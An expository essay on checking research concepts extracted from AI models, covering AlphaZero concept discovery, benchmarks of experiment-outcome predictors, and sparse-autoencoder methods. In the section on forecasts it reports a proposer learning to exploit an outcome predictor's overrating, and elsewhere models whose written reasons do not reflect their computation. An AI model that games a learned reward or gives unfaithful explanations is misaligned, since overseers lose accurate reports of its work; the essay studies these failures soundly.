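# Using small experiments to test research judgments extracted from AI models

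## How concepts taken from a chess program were checked, and why research has no such check

Research taste is the ability to judge in advance which ideas or experiments are worth pursuing. People who train neural networks acquire it over years of watching some changes work and others fail, and they can seldom state what they have learned. A language model trained on a large number of research results may acquire something similar. If it ranks new proposals better than chance, its weights presumably contain some basis for the ranking, and interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained networks, offers ways to look for it. An extracted concept is a rule or feature found in this way that is claimed to explain some of the model's judgments.

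Suppose the model favours proposals that remove a component from a training recipe over proposals that add one, and researchers find a pattern in its internal activity that tracks the difference. They now have a rule that simplifications help more often than additions do. The rule may be true of neural networks in general, or it may reflect which results people write up or a quirk of this one model. Researchers could test it directly by training large models with and without a series of simplifications, but this costs far too much to do often. An expensive, full-scale experiment whose result researchers want to know is called a target experiment, and a cheap experiment run in its place is called a proxy experiment. It is still unclear how far proxy experiments can settle whether an extracted concept is true, and the best place to begin is a case in which researchers had something better than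 proxies.

That case is chess. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and soon played far better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) showed that many concepts familiar to human players can be found in the program's network, although it had not been trained on human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) then looked for concepts that human players lack in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

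### Finding a concept in the network

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses those outputs to explore continuations and chooses the line it rates highest. Schut and colleagues built their method on the search's record of the lines it explored and rejected.

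For a given starting position they took the chosen line and a rejected one, ran the positions along both through the network, and recorded the activations, the numbers that a layer of the network puts out, at each step. They represented a concept as a direction in the space of those activations, that is, as a vector v, and searched for the v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t up to T,

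where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the chosen and the rejected line. The constraint requires the concept to be more strongly present along the line AlphaZero chose. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and making it small drives most entries to zero. Sparsity was the team's way of pinning down their definition of a concept as a "unit of knowledge", with nothing irrelevant in it. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as printed, so one has to read it as demanding some margin.)

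A plan can also be good because of what it prevents, and for such cases the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts in the search, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also branched off further rejected lines from later points in the chosen one. Each of these rejected lines adds constraints, which makes a vector less likely to satisfy them all by accident.

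To steer the search towards advanced ideas, the team also compared two versions of AlphaZero and kept positions where they disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 61% of the points. For the same reason, the team concentrated on two late layers of the network in which AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions than grandmaster games did (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer, and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other).

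A vector found in this way has no name or description. To see what it stands for, the team collected other positions that satisfy the same constraints, which they called prototypes. In one prototype, most players would continue a direct attack on the enemy king with a rook capture. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, and by its evaluation no other plan keeps the advantage. The team describes the underlying concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but cautions that any such label oversimplifies.

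### Two filters and four grandmasters

Many vectors that meet the constraints are useless because they restate familiar ideas or fit only one position. The team therefore first tested whether each concept could be taught to a student network. The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, a copy of the network from partway through its training, so it already understood chess. For each concept, the team picked the latest checkpoint whose preferred move matched the finished program's on fewer than 20% of the test positions. They trained this student on some of the concept's prototypes, pushing its move probabilities towards the finished program's, and then counted how often the two chose the same move on prototypes the student had not seen.

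Any lesson from a stronger player might help a weaker one, so the team also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less than students taught from prototypes. Fifty passes over a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of ordinary self-play. But students taught from prototypes also did better on random positions than students taught from random positions, so part of the gain may come from the prototypes being instructive chess in general, whatever concept they share. The paper reports that this stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

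The second filter tested for novelty. The team built one set of basis vectors from AlphaZero's games and another from human games, using AlphaZero's network's representations of both, and tried to reconstruct each concept from each set. They kept a concept only if the AlphaZero set gave a smaller error no matter how many basis vectors they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every thousand candidate vectors, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

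In the last test, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they solved new puzzles drawn from the same concepts, without ever seeing a label for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
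| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues give the average rise as 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. Thirteen whole-number changes that add up to eleven, with eight rises and two falls, have an ordinary standard error of at least 0.3, so the average is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The rise is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported standard error implies.

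It is also uncertain what caused the grandmasters' improvement. The paper concedes that they may simply have learned to look for strange moves, but replies that players of this class look for non-obvious ideas anyway. A control would have answered this worry better. The student networks had one, which used random AlphaZero positions, but the grandmasters did not. The paper calls the result a proof of concept, which seems about right.

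### Where the game does the work

A puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, and the student network was scored the same way. At both stages, AlphaZero supplied the concept and the correct answers. In most fields, that circularity would invalidate the check. A student network can learn a teacher's bad habits as easily as its good ones, because training rewards only agreement with the teacher. If AlphaZero had been a weak player that often made pointless queen moves, a vector for those moves could have satisfied the constraints and passed as teachable. It could also have passed as novel if humans avoid such moves.

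Agreement with AlphaZero is a fair measure of good chess only because AlphaZero has beaten strong opponents over very many games, and the rules determine who wins each game. That record comes from outside the study, so the check is not circular. In *The Legibility Problem*, an essay on scientific results that people cannot follow, Carter (2026) makes the general point that players trust engines whose moves they do not understand because the engines are plainly stronger.

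The method's dependence on the game is easy to miss because it is never stated. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut's (2025) doctoral thesis, sets out a general procedure with four stages: decide what an explanation should achieve, locate the concept, verify that it influences the model's behaviour, and translate it into a form that people can use. Verification here means showing that the model uses the concept. No stage checks whether the concept is correct. This omission does little harm in chess, but applying the procedure unchanged to a model of research would produce concepts that the model demonstrably uses and that might all be false.

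Even in chess, a program can win nearly every game and still misjudge a certain kind of position, so its record shows that it is strong overall but not that each of its ideas is right. A grandmaster who noticed such a misjudgment and chose a better move would fail the puzzle under the scoring rule. But in chess, people can resolve such a dispute by playing the position out both ways, many times if necessary, and comparing the results.

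A more recent study tests chess ideas one at a time. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked eight language models to explain why one move is better than another using motifs, which are short programs that return true or false for any position. These motifs come from language models commenting on an engine's choices rather than from inside the engine, so the study measures whether an idea is sound but not whether the engine uses it.

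For each of 100 starting positions, the engine Stockfish 18 generated positions where the better move's advantage survives and positions that follow from the weaker move. A model saw four of each. Press and Golubev then scored the model's motifs on 24 unseen positions, including eight from a third group, "nearby negatives". They made each of these by following the good line for a while and then having the favoured side play a weaker move that loses the advantage. The resulting board looks much like the good ones, so a motif that relies on an incidental feature of the position will fail on it. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

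Most of the motifs that the models offered when asked directly scored poorly. One amounted to "White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5". It fitted every example the model had seen, but it also held on every nearby negative, and it scored zero. Direct answers averaged 0.079 across the eight models. The average rose to 0.235 when the models proposed motifs in a loop that tested each one against 200,000 positions that an engine had already evaluated.

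Fifteen titled players also judged pairs of these explanations without knowing the scores. They preferred the higher-scoring one 60.8% of the time, with a 95% interval from 49.8% to 71.5%, so across all answers their preference is hard to distinguish from chance. The preference was clearer on questions where the players agreed with one another. Two players who saw the same question chose the same explanation 63% of the time. Where no engine exists, expert opinion is often the only check available, and relying on it here would have meant accepting many ideas that tests with the engine showed to be accidents.

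### What a small training run keeps of the game

Schut and colleagues say they chose chess partly because the value of a concept is easier to validate there than at the frontier of science or medicine. Four separate features of the game make validation easier, and not all of them are lost when the subject is AI research and the test is a small training run.

First, the rules of chess are fixed, so an idea that was sound when AlphaZero trained is still sound now. A single training run also has fixed rules, in the sense that its code, data and settings determine the result apart from a little randomness, and another laboratory can repeat it. But the field around the run is less stable, and a simplification that helps with this year's architecture and data may not help with next year's. Carter argues that a stronger engine cannot change how the pieces move, while a more capable scientific intelligence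 could change the concepts a science uses to describe its subject. A research concept therefore needs a statement of the conditions under which it is supposed to hold, which is mostly unnecessary for a chess concept.

Chess also has exact scoring, and the score measures what the player wants, which is to win. A training run is usually scored by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is precise and easy to obtain, but it differs slightly between runs that vary only in their random starting point and the order of their data. People use it as a stand-in for what they want, such as a model that writes correct programs or answers questions honestly, and it tracks these goals with varying success. A small run therefore still provides a score, but the score has some noise, and researchers must infer from it how well the model does what they want.

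The clearest checks play out the alternative that was not chosen. In one of the grandmasters' puzzles, AlphaZero puts its bishop on g5 instead of e3, the natural square, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then drops back to e3 anyway. This apparently wasteful detour matters later in the line, when White gives up the queen. Schut and colleagues report that White stands better after the sacrifice if the pawn is on h6 and has a losing position if it is not. Such a comparison isolates the one feature on which the idea depends, and it takes very little effort on a chessboard.

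The published record of AI research contains few pairs of models that differ only in whether they use a given method, since a laboratory that adopts a new method for its largest model rarely trains a second model of that size without it. With small models, anyone can train both versions, keep everything else the same, and repeat the pair until the noise averages out. They can also write a nearby negative, which is a proposal worded like the successful ones but without the property that the concept picks out. The procedure uses small runs mainly because they allow these comparisons.

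Fourth, the chess concepts were tested at full scale, and a small research experiment offers no such test. A chess puzzle uses the full board and the full rules, so nothing has to be extrapolated from a smaller game. A proxy experiment is small by definition, so its result bears on the target experiment only if the comparison comes out the same way at both sizes. This assumption doesn't always hold, and the small run alone can't show whether it does.

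A set of proxy experiments is a partial simulator of the target experiments, because it can answer only some questions about them. Proxy experiments can show directly whether one recipe beats another in a small model, as precisely as the experimenter's budget allows. They also give evidence, of uncertain strength, about whether the same recipe wins in a model a thousand times larger. They may give no evidence about abilities that small models lack altogether, and when the product of research is an argument or a definition, there is no experiment to run.

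Before anyone looked inside AlphaZero, its results had established that it contained knowledge worth extracting. A small training run does not replace that evidence. A model that ranks research ideas has no such record until someone measures how often its forecasts come true, and even then the record applies only to the kinds of cases measured. A strong record in chess may not carry over even to a close variant. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a network that plays at an Elo rating of 2750, a level few human players have ever reached. The same network drops to somewhere near amateur strength in Chess960, which shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns and keeps nearly every other rule the same.

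## Checking that the model can predict experimental results at all

An outcome predictor is a model that forecasts the result of an experiment from a description of it, without running it. A model of research has to be a good one before it is worth searching for concepts. If its forecasts are guesses, a pattern in its activations can at best explain why it guesses as it does, and nobody should spend training runs on that. (Forecasting which proposal experts would prefer is a different task, useful mainly where no experiment exists.)

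AlphaZero built its track record by winning games. For research, people have had to compile a track record from experiments that were run for other reasons, and what a good score means depends heavily on how they compiled it.

### Which of two published ideas won

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built what they describe as the first benchmark for this task. Each item gives a research goal, defined by a set of standard tests with numerical scores, and summaries of two competing ideas, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The predictor must name the idea that won on more of the tests. The team took ideas and scores from papers at the main AI conferences, and paired only ideas from the same paper because settings differ too much between papers. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three tests.

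This left 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair contains at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of their base model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers. The share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% in the first round of cross-checking to 2.5% in the fourth.

In the finished system, a search agent looks for related papers from before the cut-off date and summarises each one with the question in mind. A copy of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned (trained further) on the 6,000 pairs, then reads the summaries and picks a winner. It was right on 77.0% of the test pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% with the same search agent, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 did about as well or slightly better.

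The older GPT-3.5 improved far less with the same training, from 45.0% to 53.7%. The training pairs therefore probably don't contain an easy trick that any model could learn, and GPT-4.1 probably already had much of the knowledge it uses after fine-tuning. So a poor score without fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model has no judgments worth extracting.

Fine-tuning worked only when the training data contained answers without reasoning. When the team trained GPT-4.1 on its own reasoning, keeping only the reasoning that led to a correct answer, accuracy was about 48%. The version that predicts well doesn't explain its choices, and Wen and colleagues call it a black box. Concept extraction is an attempt to explain those choices.

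### What counts as guessing

Language models often favour an option because of its place in the prompt, so Wen and colleagues asked about every pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted the pair as wrong if the two answers disagreed. The rule is sensible, but it changes what guessing would score. A predictor that guesses at random each time is right both times on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the idea listed first scores zero. A predictor with no knowledge reaches 50% only if it arbitrarily picks one idea and sticks with it in both orders.

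Wen and colleagues conclude that models without fine-tuning do no better than random guessing. Whether that is true depends on how often their two answers agreed, which the score alone does not reveal. Where the answers disagree, exactly one of them is right. If *a* is the score under the rule and *c* is the share of pairs with matching answers, the accuracy of single answers is

*a* + (1 − *c*)/2.

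For GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning, *a* is 0.519 and *c* could be anything from 0.519 to 1, so its single answers were right somewhere between 52% and 76% of the time. It may have been barely able to predict which ideas work, or it may have predicted fairly well but often changed its answer with the order of the options. The gain from fine-tuning is uncertain for the same reason, since part of it may come from the model learning to give the same answer in both orders.

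The human experts answered each pair once, so guessing would score 50% for them. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, and gave each of 45 pairs to five of them. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Even a panel made up of the best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact by their scores on the same pairs, got only 27. As a group, the experts did no better than guessing, even though they were judging work in their own field. But the system led the majority vote by only seven pairs, and a 95% interval for its score alone runs from about 50% to 77%.

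A further test used unpublished ideas from an earlier study, in which an AI agent and human researchers each proposed new prompting methods and other researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline, which left 33 pairs after they removed ties. The system was right on 21 of them, or 63.6%. Because the ideas were unpublished, memory can't explain this score, and the test comes closest to how someone would use an extracted concept. It is also the smallest test in the study, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 78%.

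The team also checked whether the system was relying on shortcuts. Because both ideas in a pair come from one paper, a predictor might learn to spot the paper's own method, which is usually newer and usually wins. Accuracy was about the same whether the newer idea won or lost, which is evidence against that explanation. The system slightly favoured ideas with longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference.

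Wen and colleagues then had a language model propose hundreds of other possible shortcuts and kept 289 that they could test. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs where the shortcut would have given the right answer and 68.5% where it would have given the wrong one. The gap was wider for some shortcuts, such as picking the idea more closely tailored to a specific domain, where accuracy was 80.6% when that idea won and 62.0% when it lost. They accept that they cannot rule out that the system relies on spurious features. This is a practical problem for extraction, because a preference for specialised ideas is the sort of simple, strong pattern that an interpretability method is likely to find first.

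### A small model does as well, at least at home

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got a similar score from a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs from the NLP leaderboards on Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results, and used 10,619 for training and 869 for testing. For each pair, the model had to predict which one did better on a specific benchmark. They kept the rule about swapped orders and reported that random guessing would score 25%.

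Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored 20% before fine-tuning and 77.1% after. OpenAI's GPT-5, without fine-tuning, scored 61.1%. By the formula above, GPT-5's single answers must have been right at least 61% of the time, so it was clearly doing better than chance. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was right on 71% of pairs whose scores were about one standard deviation apart on their leaderboard, and on about 85% of pairs further apart.

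The team divided the pairs by idea and not by date, so the models may have read about some of the test results during their original training, which could inflate these figures. For a stricter test, the team took 705 pairs from outside NLP with results from 2024 or later. The best version scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The best version's single answers were therefore right between 49% and 75% of the time, so it is unclear how much of the skill carried over to these pairs. There is better evidence of transfer from the test set of Wen and colleagues, where the best version scored 67.5% with no further training, though this was still almost ten points below the fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

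Mule and colleagues also trained some versions to write out reasons before answering, by rewarding correct predictions. The version that did best on both of these outside tests wrote shorter and shorter reasons as training went on. These were often reduced to superficial remarks, such as that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Anyone who took the concept from the model's written explanations would have learned little more than "newer is better". The basis of a good forecast has to be extracted from what the model computes, because its stated reasons may not reflect that computation.

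### Forecasting how much a change helps

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict scores instead of choosing between two ideas, so the predictions also show how large a difference the models expect. They started from working solutions to eight old competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, and had three AI models propose and carry out 288 changes. Half the time they asked for improvements, and half the time for plausible changes that would make the score worse. Five models, none of them fine-tuned for the task, then saw the code, its current score and each proposed change, and predicted the new score. The table covers the 269 changes that gave usable results.

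| Model | R² | Slope | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the actual results account for. The slope is how much the predicted change rises, on average, when the actual change rises by one unit. All five models had slopes below 1 and large changes came out larger than predicted, so Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also have a slope below 1, because it would shade its predictions towards the average when unsure. Its slope would equal R², whereas all five models' slopes are higher than their R². Dividing R² by the slope gives the average actual change for each unit of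 predicted change. This is about 0.8 for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 for Kimi K3, so real effects tended to be smaller than these two models predicted.

Accuracy also varied by task. Opus 5.5 reached an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. In one dog-breed experiment, which made the penalty on large weights in the initial classifier ten times stronger, Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00. The successes may come partly from memory, since people have discussed these competitions in public for years. Each change was also tested in only one run of at most 15 minutes, so some of the unexplained variation is random noise.

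In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts about language models. They use "research world model" to mean a single outcome predictor that serves many research settings and can draw on records of earlier experiments. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine settings, which had taken 171,862 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The predictor was an unmodified Claude Opus 5, with or without some records of earlier experiments in its prompt. They scored it by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the changes matches the real order and 0 when the two are unrelated.

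With no records, Opus 5 averaged 0.63 across five setups for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from raw text. A simple method that copied the results of similar changes from the other setups scored 0.36. This is probably the best evidence so far that a general-purpose model has usable knowledge about training and does more than look up similar cases. For example, the copying method failed on a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's weights. It predicted a gain because similar changes had mostly helped in other setups. But the standard recipe in the new setup already used Muon, and the variant made things worse, a loss that Opus 5 predicted almost exactly.

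Even so, records from the other four pretraining setups raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. In a separate test on five settings, records from the same setting raised it from 0.51 to 0.77. The team also compared 13 models on one setup, and the worst model with records (0.64) did better than the best model without them (0.62).

If the predictor's accuracy comes from records in the prompt, the model may be finding a regularity in those records rather than using one stored in its weights. A researcher who wants to extract a concept from the weights should therefore measure the predictor's accuracy without the records.

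In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the logs of 497,056 programs that AI agents had written for 17 Kaggle tasks. The model predicts what a program will print, including error messages and the final score. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models that the team prompted without fine-tuning. But more than half of the training programs crashed, and much of the model's skill is in predicting crashes, which has little to do with research taste.

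The model's predicted scores came within 5% of the real ones for 78.1% of the programs that produced a score. Copying the score of the most similar program in the training data came that close for 55.6%. An outcome predictor should beat this kind of lookup before anyone concludes that it has learned a general rule. The match with real output dropped to 53.3% on three tasks that Ko and colleagues had kept out of training.

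The main change since 2025 is that general-purpose models can now usefully forecast some experiments without fine-tuning, and can roughly estimate the size of an effect. The studies' tasks differ too much for their scores to show how fast forecasting has improved. Predictors still have trouble with close comparisons, fields they have not trained on, and how long a program will take to run. Even with records, Opus 5 did worse on reinforcement learning for code (0.62) than on pretraining changes in the same test (0.90 in one setup). None of these studies tested forecasts against training runs as large as those laboratories use for their leading models. The pretraining experiments by Wang and colleagues used models of 100 to 190 million parameters.

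### Why a forecast cannot stand in for a run

A predictor that ranks changes this well with one model call could, in principle, replace the proxy experiments for testing whether an extracted concept is true. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They wanted to train a model to propose better changes to training recipes, which meant scoring about 25,600 proposals. They estimated that running every proposal would take over a million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. Instead, they used GPT-6 Sol, with 100 real experiments in its prompt, to predict outcomes, and rewarded the proposer for changes that the predictor rated highly.

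At step 16 of training, the predictor put 72% of pairs of proposals in the right order. By step 128 this had fallen to 37%, worse than chance. Accuracy fell because the proposer had learned to make the kinds of proposal that the unchanged predictor overrated, and the 100 experiments provided little evidence about those. One such proposal changed the optimizer in a setup called NanoChat. The predictor predicted a clear gain, but the real result was a clear loss. Even so, the share of NanoChat proposals with this change had risen from 30% to 79% by step 64.

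Lin and colleagues fixed this by periodically testing some of the proposals that the predictor rated highest and adding the results to its prompt. The predictor was useful only with these regular corrections. With them, it still ordered 61% of pairs correctly at step 128, and the share of proposals with the bad optimizer change fell to 8%. The trained proposer went on to beat GPT-6 Sol at suggesting changes that worked.

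Testing an extracted concept is prone to the same failure. A researcher who writes proposals that fit the concept especially well is choosing the cases the model rates highest, and these will include the ones it overrates. The model's own forecasts cannot reveal the overrating, because the concept came from the same model.

Suppose again that the extracted concept is "simplifications help more often than additions." Authors mostly publish the simplifications that work, so a model trained on their papers will predict that simplifications work. The extraction would capture that tendency accurately, and the model's forecasts for new simplifications would then seem to confirm the concept. A second model from another company would be only a slightly better check, since it was trained on largely the same papers. The five models that Bansal and colleagues tested come from four companies, and all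 five predicted effects that were too large on average.

A check on a concept needs errors that are independent of the concept's own, and this matters more than the check's average accuracy. A single small run is noisy, and a predictor that draws on hundreds of past experiments may well be right more often when the difference between two recipes is slight. But the noise in a run is unrelated to which results people chose to publish, and repeating the run reduces it, whereas asking the predictor again does not reduce its bias.

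Most published experiments are small because few researchers can afford large ones, so the predictor may have learned rules that hold only for small models. Small proxy experiments share this weakness, because they would confirm such a rule without showing that it fails for larger models.

Outcome predictors can still help to decide which proxy experiments to run. Ko and colleagues ran programs mostly when their model's confidence was low, which saved 30–40% of the execution time with little effect on the results. When the aim is to find out where a predictor is wrong, the results of Lin and colleagues favour running the proposals it rates highest. Doing so led to an average improvement in loss of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, against 10.8 when they picked proposals at random. Tests of an extracted concept would likewise begin with the proposals that score highest on it, since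 an error there would do the most damage.

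## Turning an extracted concept into predictions that can fail

To find the proposals that score highest on a concept, researchers need a way to compute the score. In an invented example, researchers extract the concept "stricter removal of duplicate text makes better training data" from an outcome predictor that forecasts well. Text collected from the web contains many copies and near-copies of the same pages. Engineers usually delete some of them before training a language model, and a stricter rule also deletes pages that are less alike. The concept is plausible because a model probably learns little from rereading a page. But it could be false, because a strict rule leaves less text to train on and may delete good pages along with the copies.

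### How a concept scores a new idea

Researchers may have extracted the concept as a direction v in the predictor's activations, as Schut and colleagues did for AlphaZero. To compare two proposals, they give the predictor each proposal's description, record the activations z at one layer, and compute the dot product v·z. They predict that the proposal with the larger product will win.

A direction fitted on one kind of input may work less well on another. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, a direction for well-placed knights classified 83.6% of ordinary chess positions correctly but only 72.4% of Chess960 positions. A direction fitted on Chess960 positions alone did no better on them, so they may be harder to classify. A direction fitted on published abstracts could also be less accurate on the rough proposals that researchers write for themselves.

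Another form is a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. It turns each activation vector x into a longer list of numbers z, called features, most of which are zero:

z = ReLU(TopK(W(x − b) + c)).

TopK keeps only the K largest entries, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b and c so that the network rebuilds x from z as accurately as possible. Because only a few features can be active for each piece of text, a feature often comes to track one recognisable idea, such as "citations in scientific papers". A proposal's score is the feature's average value over the words of its description.

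The third form is a sentence, which people can apply without access to the model. Usually a language model writes the sentence after comparing texts where the feature is strong with texts where it is absent. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a common check, in which a model uses only the sentence to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and researchers correlate its predictions with the feature's actual values. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, warns that ready-made descriptions of features usually fit poorly on text unlike the autoencoder's training data. Anyone using them on research proposals should rewrite them and check them on held-out proposals.

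A feature alone doesn't give a prediction, because it can be active whichever side a proposal takes. The feature in the example would be something like "strict removal of duplicates", and it would be active in any proposal on that subject, including one against strict removal. The claim that strict removal helps comes from the relation between the feature and the model's forecasts, so researchers have to record the sign of that relation along with the feature.

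### Sparse autoencoders as a source of hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built a method that derives candidate rules from texts. They trained an autoencoder on numerical summaries of the texts, selected the features that best predicted an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and had a language model describe each one. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as the methods they compared it with.

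Sparse autoencoders have done badly elsewhere. On 113 tasks of recognising a known concept, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers built on an autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers built on the model's own activations. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply that such tasks begin with a concept somebody has already specified, and argue that autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. The same five people developed the hypothesis method, so they are not neutral, but the distinction is sound, and concept extraction does look for concepts that nobody has specified yet. This supports using autoencoders to list candidates, though each candidate still needs a test.

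The closest published work on research itself is *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* by McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026). They had two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model summarise each of 38,639 computer-science papers in three sentences. They then averaged the autoencoder features over each summary and trained decision trees to tell papers in the top quarter from papers in the bottom quarter, as ranked by citations and by two measures of the journal's standing. The trees were right 68% of the time for citations and 75% and 73% for the two journal measures. An ordinary text classifier scored 65%, 81% and 83%.

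The features that predicted citations included one for surveys and literature reviews and one for fashionable technologies such as big data and cloud computing. Another probably tracked the length of the text, although McCoubrey and colleagues had used three-sentence summaries to keep length from distorting the results. These features may well help explain which papers attract citations, but they are not evidence that a method will work. The team also did not test whether changing a feature changes any of the model's judgments.

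Researchers can screen out some of these features at the selection stage. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that the selection step can use any statistical model. Researchers can therefore include length, date and subject in the model, and keep only features that add predictive information beyond those variables.

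In other recent work on research taste, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model to judge ideas from citation data, and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) has language models rate research directions on six written criteria, including novelty and parsimony. Neither looks for features inside a network. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have extracted a concept from inside a model trained on research results, turned it into predictions and checked them against experiments. Evidence on each step comes from separate studies, most of them about other subjects.

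### Correlation with a forecast and influence on it

Suppose the predictor's forecasts rise whenever the duplicate-removal feature is active. Teams that discuss duplicates in their proposals may also tend to prepare their data carefully in other ways, and the predictor may be responding to signs of that care instead. Deleting the feature would then leave the forecasts unchanged.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how often this kind of mistake occurs. In one example, which they chose after the main analysis, Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting the feature ranked first by statistical association with the answer to zero had almost no effect. Setting the feature ranked 23rd to zero raised the probability to 0.403.

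They also compared two ways of predicting whether deleting a feature would raise or lower the model's output. The first extrapolated from the correlation between feature and output, and it got the direction right in only 17–35% of cases where the deletion had an effect. This is worse than a coin toss, perhaps partly because the method often predicts no change for features that are active early in a text. The second used the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, and it was right in 91–97% of cases.

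Correlations fail here, and more data of the same kind may not help, because ordinary text shows only how the output varies across the activation patterns it produces, while deleting a feature can create a pattern outside that range. Two models could give identical outputs on every text in the sample and still respond to the deletion in opposite ways. Researchers with access to the model can avoid the problem with little compute by ranking candidate features by gradient and then deleting the top-ranked ones to confirm the effect.

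### Three tests of the same concept

The *influence test* checks whether the model uses the concept. Researchers strengthen or delete the concept inside the predictor, without changing the proposal it reads, and see whether the forecast rises or falls as expected. They repeat this with random directions of the same size, since any large disturbance may move a forecast. The test needs no experimental results, so it takes few resources.

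Passing an influence test shows that a concept affects the predictor, not that the concept is true. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan built on an algorithm that predicts judges' decisions about defendants, and had people work out which features of a defendant's face it was responding to. One was how well-groomed the defendant looked. That finding is likewise about the judges whose decisions the algorithm predicts.

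The *prediction test* measures how well the concept predicts experimental results. Researchers score pairs of proposals by the concept alone and count how often the higher-scoring proposal gets the better result when someone runs both. They should do this once with the feature's own score and once with scores from a reader applying the sentence that describes the concept. If the feature's scores predict results and the reader's do not, the sentence misdescribes the feature.

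In the *teaching test*, a person or a second model learns the concept and then forecasts results. Researchers compare these forecasts with those of a learner who was taught a control statement instead, a comparison the grandmasters' test lacked. For the example, a good control would be a sentence of similar length, confidence and subject, such as "stricter removal of short pages makes better training data".

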